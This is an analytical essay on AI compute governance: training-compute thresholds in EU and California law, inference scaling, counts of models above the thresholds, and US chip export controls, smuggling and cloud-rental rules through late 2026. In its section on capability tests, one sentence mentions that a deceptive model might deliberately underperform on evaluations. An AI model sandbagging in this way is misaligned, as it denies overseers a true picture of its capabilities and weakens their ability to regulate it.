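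Training also becomes more efficient over time, which helps both small developers and the largest ones. If it becomes ten times more efficient, a capability that once cost $100 million to train costs $10 million, which Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, which they call the performance effect.

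Regulators would therefore have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve to keep covering a given capability, but that would bring in more and more small developers. They could instead raise it to cover only the leading developers, but more models with once-advanced capabilities would then fall below it. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 operations but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do. The AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the Act's drafters confused the effect of cheaper chips with that of better algorithms.

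### Reasoning models and inference

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can gain accuracy from extra compute each time it runs. Heim discussed the implications for governance on his blog that autumn. A training-compute threshold does not count the compute used to run a model, and the 2025 study he co-wrote acknowledges that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

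In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the extra inference compute goes mainly into answering users, it could derail governance by training-compute thresholds. A user who pays for enough inference might get the performance of a model above the threshold from one below it. Developers can also use inference during training, for instance by running a model many times on hard problems and training its successor on the best solutions. Ord finds the consequences of this less clear, with possibilities ranging from renewed growth in training to a cycle in which each model helps produce a better one. A GovAI version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites Heim and Koessler and says more cautiously that the assumptions behind thresholds may be breaking down.

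Ord was writing amid reports that pre-training had stalled near the scale of GPT-4. Training runs were still growing, however. Grok-3 appeared the same month with an estimated 4.6×10^26 operations, about 22 times GPT-4's total. Ord's distinction between inference used during training and inference after release still matters for how laws count compute. The EU's method can include much of the inference used during training, because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler's original pre-training rule would exclude it. No measure of training compute can include the inference that users run after release.

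Epoch AI thinks the training compute of o1 and o3 probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI likely built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o. Their smaller relatives, including o4-mini, are probably below that threshold, although they too use extra inference to reason. Erben and colleagues had suggested using test scores to find unreported training runs, but reasoning makes this check less reliable. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores, because inference may account for part of their performance.

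### How many models the lines now catch

In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* described models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies" and put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimated only $7 million, based on what they called an optimistic H100 rental price of $1.80 an hour. At that price and the speed Meta's chips achieved, the run would cost about $13 million, which many companies could afford.

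By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

Forecasts made that year show both counts rising quickly:

- Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.
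- Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 the central projection is over 200.

The EU's threshold therefore now covers more models than it was meant to. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, a level GPT-4 passed in 2023. Many models above that threshold no longer match the leaders, and their developers must either accept the extra duties or argue that their models should be exempt. Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 so that it would select only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch AI's central projection, even 10^26 would cover too many models by early 2027. Training costs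 have grown more slowly of late, which makes a lower count more plausible, but the threshold will still need to be raised regularly. The study recommends reviewing it twice a year.

A threshold could instead move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, close to what Erben and colleagues wanted. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, and one company's huge run could suddenly exempt its rivals' models. A moving threshold suits a government that wants early warning of new capabilities, but not one that wants to supervise every model able to do a particular kind of harm, because such models would eventually fall below it.

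### Measuring capability or spending instead

Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, and Heim and Koessler want them used to decide which safeguards a model needs. But they doubt that tests can replace training compute as the first filter. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove its absence. A developer can also choose favourable tests, and a deceptive model might deliberately underperform. "Effective compute" would address the problem of rising efficiency by adjusting training compute for better algorithms, but researchers have not agreed how to measure it. The number of users gives some indication of how much harm a failure could do, but only after release.

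Another option is to regulate developers by how much they spend on AI. This would capture the experiments, synthetic data and reasoning work that a count of one model's training operations can miss, and it would avoid disputes about when an updated model becomes a new one. A fixed spending threshold also adjusts for cheaper chips, since the same money buys more compute as prices fall. But total spending doesn't show which model is dangerous, and a small team that cheaply copies a leader's methods could escape regulation.

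California's SB 53 combines the two approaches, using compute to identify models and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies that cross 10^26 will face only the lighter duties, even if their models are as capable as a larger rival's.

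## Export controls on AI chips: what the rules, the trade data and China's models show

Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips out of China. These controls take effect before anyone trains a model, because they limit who can buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Heim supports the controls but has often criticised how BIS designed and enforced them.

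### How the rules pick out chips

BIS compares chips by a measure that adjusts for number format, called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It handles 16-bit numbers at half that speed, so its TPP is the same in either format.

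The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted chips suited to large clusters, but Nvidia easily avoided it by slowing the connections. It left the chips' computing performance almost unchanged and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS dropped the connection-speed condition. It also began to count performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, so that buyers could not get around the rule by using many smaller chips.

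Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just below the new limits on arithmetic performance but had faster memory than the H100. It was poor for training but good for running models, because memory speed matters a great deal when a model works through a long chain of reasoning.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 2.0 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
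| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Licences available since January 2026, up to a cap |

Gaming hardware mostly falls outside the rules. In January 2025 Heim said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode on export controls, that most countries face limits only on data-centre chips, so "any gamer in Saudi Arabia, UAE, India is fine". Nvidia has to notify BIS when it sells the most powerful gaming chips to China. Heim expects the separation between consumer and controlled chips to weaken, because ordinary processors keep improving while the limit stays the same. He thought a high-end Apple chip might cross it one day.

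### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework prompted the podcast. The Biden administration issued it that month, shortly before leaving office. Chinese companies had been getting American chips through other countries, and the framework extended the controls to the whole world. Heim's RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes it as using compute to shape where AI spreads.

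The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy nothing. Most of the world fell in between, where a seller had three options:

- It could ship up to about 1,700 H100s under an exception, after notifying BIS.
- It could apply for an ordinary licence, which counted towards a national cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. H20s did not count.
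- The company running the data centre could become a "verified end user", which meant accounting for its chips twice a year, accepting inspections and meeting security standards.

A cloud company from the top tier needed only one such authorisation for the entire middle tier. In return, it had to keep 75 percent of its AI compute in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI compute in the United States. A middle-tier company such as G42, from the United Arab Emirates, needed a new authorisation for each country. Heim acknowledged that these rules would make it easier for companies like Microsoft to expand abroad, and harder for everyone else.

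The framework was also the first US rule to control model weights, though it covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim considered the security standards as important as the caps, because stealing weights is much like stealing chips.

One objection was that countries refused American chips would buy Chinese ones. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND who appeared on the same podcast, answered that China had one or perhaps two factories making chips at around 7 nanometres and could not fill its own companies' orders. Heim had searched a database of about 700 AI systems, which recorded the hardware for 260, and found two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. This shows that few developers had used Huawei's chips, but it is weak evidence of how many Huawei could export later. Heim himself said the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed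 China's weakness would last.

The caps were never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that this announcement was not a final action, and the framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule that removed it.

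### Matching models and total compute

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He did not think this would mean the controls had failed, because even the leading American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A country with far fewer chips can therefore still gather enough for one good model, but it will then have less left for serving users, running experiments and supporting rival developers. Heim compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers.

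Heim estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, so it could run about ten times as many "virtual employees" if AI systems come to fill that role. This assumes that both countries get similar work out of each unit of compute and that American companies find useful work for the extra capacity. He also thought the controls might eventually affect individual models. Matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more energy and be harder to engineer.

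Heim first used much of this argument in January 2025, when the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors and politicians. In a post on his blog that month, he and Huang wrote that DeepSeek's technical progress was real but did not prove the controls useless. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the flawed 2022 rule. Effective restrictions had started only in October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centres built before then.

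The low cost of V3 did not surprise them either, since training gets cheaper every year. DeepSeek also reported only the cost of the final run, and it had probably needed many more chips to discover its efficient methods by trial and error. It had owned a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had another of 50,000 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said Chinese developers needed twice the computing power for the same results, and had to double that because they used data less efficiently, for a total of four times. "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," he said.

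Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, that the controls may speed up China's progress because scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. Liang's complaint does not rule this out, because a shortage can both hold a company back and make it more inventive. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. Greater efficiency can close the gap between the two countries' best models without narrowing the gap in total computing capacity.

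*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers another reply, attributing DeepSeek's success partly to failures in the earlier controls. That is true of the H800, but a supporter could explain away any Chinese success this way. A later CSIS paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, argues that analysts alternate between praising and condemning the controls because nobody has defined success. It proposes total compute as the measure, as Heim does. This at least makes the argument testable, since a rapid rise in China's share of the world's compute while the controls were in force would be evidence against it.

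The same paper estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. For Heim's ten-to-one estimate to hold, the average chip in the United States would have to be about three times as powerful as the average chip in China. The B200 is roughly three times as powerful as the Ascend 910C, though both countries also own many older chips.

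The controls caused only part of the gap in compute. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, blamed both the controls and a shortage of capital for Chinese developers' lack of compute. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Liang said money was not the problem, but he was speaking for DeepSeek, which had a rich parent company. Without the controls, China would probably have more compute, but still much less than the United States.

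### Estimates from customs records and a sales cap

Heim also uses trade data to work out where chips go. He pointed to customs records that showed likely AI chips moving from Taiwan to Malaysia in April 2025. Customs categories do not name products, and the same category can include other computer parts, so analysts have to infer whether goods are AI chips from their value and the companies involved. The records give the country a shipment goes to first, which may not be where the chips end up.

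Even if the chips were Nvidia's, the shipments had several possible explanations. Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the Diffusion Framework's limits were due to apply from mid-May. Some of the chips may have gone on to China, and Chinese companies may have rented others in Malaysia. Customs records can help inspectors decide where to look, but they can't establish which of these things happened.

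His estimate for the H200 depends on a different assumption, that American customers bought nearly all of the chips sold. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to allow sales of the H200 to China, up to half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers. Heim put the limit at about one million chips, which is half of the roughly two million sold worldwide. If American customers bought 70 percent of those, the limit would be 700,000.

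Sales can also fall below a cap. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. Beijing had told customs agents in January to block the chip. Tang and Tran (2026) had argued in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help Chinese developers in the short term without changing China's drive to replace American chips. Beijing's decision supports the second part of that argument, and it means that the Chinese government chose to accept part of the country's chip shortage in 2026.

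### What China can make

In the biggest failure Heim describes, TSMC made about three million chip dies in Taiwan for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. Heim calculated that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, and he blamed TSMC for not carrying out basic checks on its customer. Chinese companies also stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for several years, because news of the December 2024 restrictions had leaked that July.

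Once these stocks run out, Huawei will depend on what Chinese factories can produce. These factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and that the share of working chips is about a third as high. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI described the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

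Production has nevertheless grown. Eye on China puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent in 2025, up from below 10 percent in 2020, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent. Because the controls restricted that market, these shares exaggerate how much output has increased. Even so, they suggest that the shortage Goodrich described had begun to ease, as he said it might.

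Heim predicted that the controls would matter more as clusters grew. In January 2025 he and Huang wrote that China was still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. By April 2026, according to Chan, American sites were reaching gigawatt scale. Heim roughly equates three of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs with one B200, so matching a site with 300,000 B200s would take about 900,000 910Cs.

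Chinese models have come close to American ones. Eye on China reports no significant gap at first glance, although the strongest publicly available models in late 2026 are still American and some months ahead. Heim therefore slightly overestimated China in his forecast for 2025, but he was right that a country could be close behind in models despite being far behind in compute.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

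Heim wrote in April 2025 that estimates of smuggling typically ran to tens of thousands of chips, far fewer than TSMC had made for Huawei, but that gap may since have closed. *No Red Flags*, a 2026 SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The cluster that Amazon announced would use about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million H100s. The true number depends on the mix of models, but on this estimate smuggling is about as large a leak as TSMC's production for Huawei.

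Inspections have not always helped. On the podcast, Goodrich described reports of a data centre whose operators packed up the chips and shipped them out after Nvidia had checked it once. Other buyers may not have needed to hide what they were doing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, American officials feared in June 2026 that Chinese companies had acquired Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad. New guidance that month was meant to close this loophole.

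It was even simpler for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Patel named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Heim warned on the ChinaTalk podcast that the Diffusion Framework did not deal with such rentals, since Chinese companies could use chips that never entered China.

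Rented chips complicate the total-compute argument, because a count of the chips inside each country overstates the American lead if Chinese companies use some of the chips located elsewhere. The Asia Society replies that pushing Chinese companies to rent chips abroad shows the controls are working, because renting adds to the companies' difficulties. A renter pays the owner's profit margin and can lose access overnight, but while it has access it can train models and serve users as well as any other customer.

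Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses such evidence to argue that people will get round any single point of control. It points to more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a grey market that grows faster than the agencies policing it, and recommends adding other measures, such as compute thresholds and limits on access to running models. Heim partly agrees. He and Huang wrote that AI capabilities would spread regardless and that the controls could only buy time to prepare defences. Heim and Chatham House differ over how much that time is worth, which depends on whether governments use it.

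### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally issued a rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. This limit equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. It also covers later changes of use, so an owner cannot buy chips for one customer and then rent them to a Chinese one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

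This closes much of the gap Heim described in January 2025 and follows his suggestion that governments control the use of computing power as well as the sale of chips. But the limit applies only to a single data centre or to several that share their work. As Morrison Foerster describes it, a Chinese company might stay within the rules by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could still run experiments and serve users, the activities that matter most in Heim's argument about total compute.

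The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for outside designers. Such checks might have exposed Huawei's orders at TSMC. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so American cloud companies keep some of the advantage that the Diffusion Framework would have given them.

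The list of five countries may soon change. When the Trump administration abandoned the framework, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that controls on one set of countries would push smuggling to another, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America". It added that if officials eventually tired of this, they might return to something like the old tiers. The controls already cover one Latin American country, Brazil.

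Heim's most general complaint was that the government acted "too little, too late". The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers, supports him. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but he was back in the job by 4 December.

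Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS (2026) said when it announced the new rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, an unusual admission from the agency responsible for export controls. Heim had wanted BIS to be able to act quickly. The rule gives BIS new powers over rented chips but does not protect it from the kind of diplomatic pressure Trump described.
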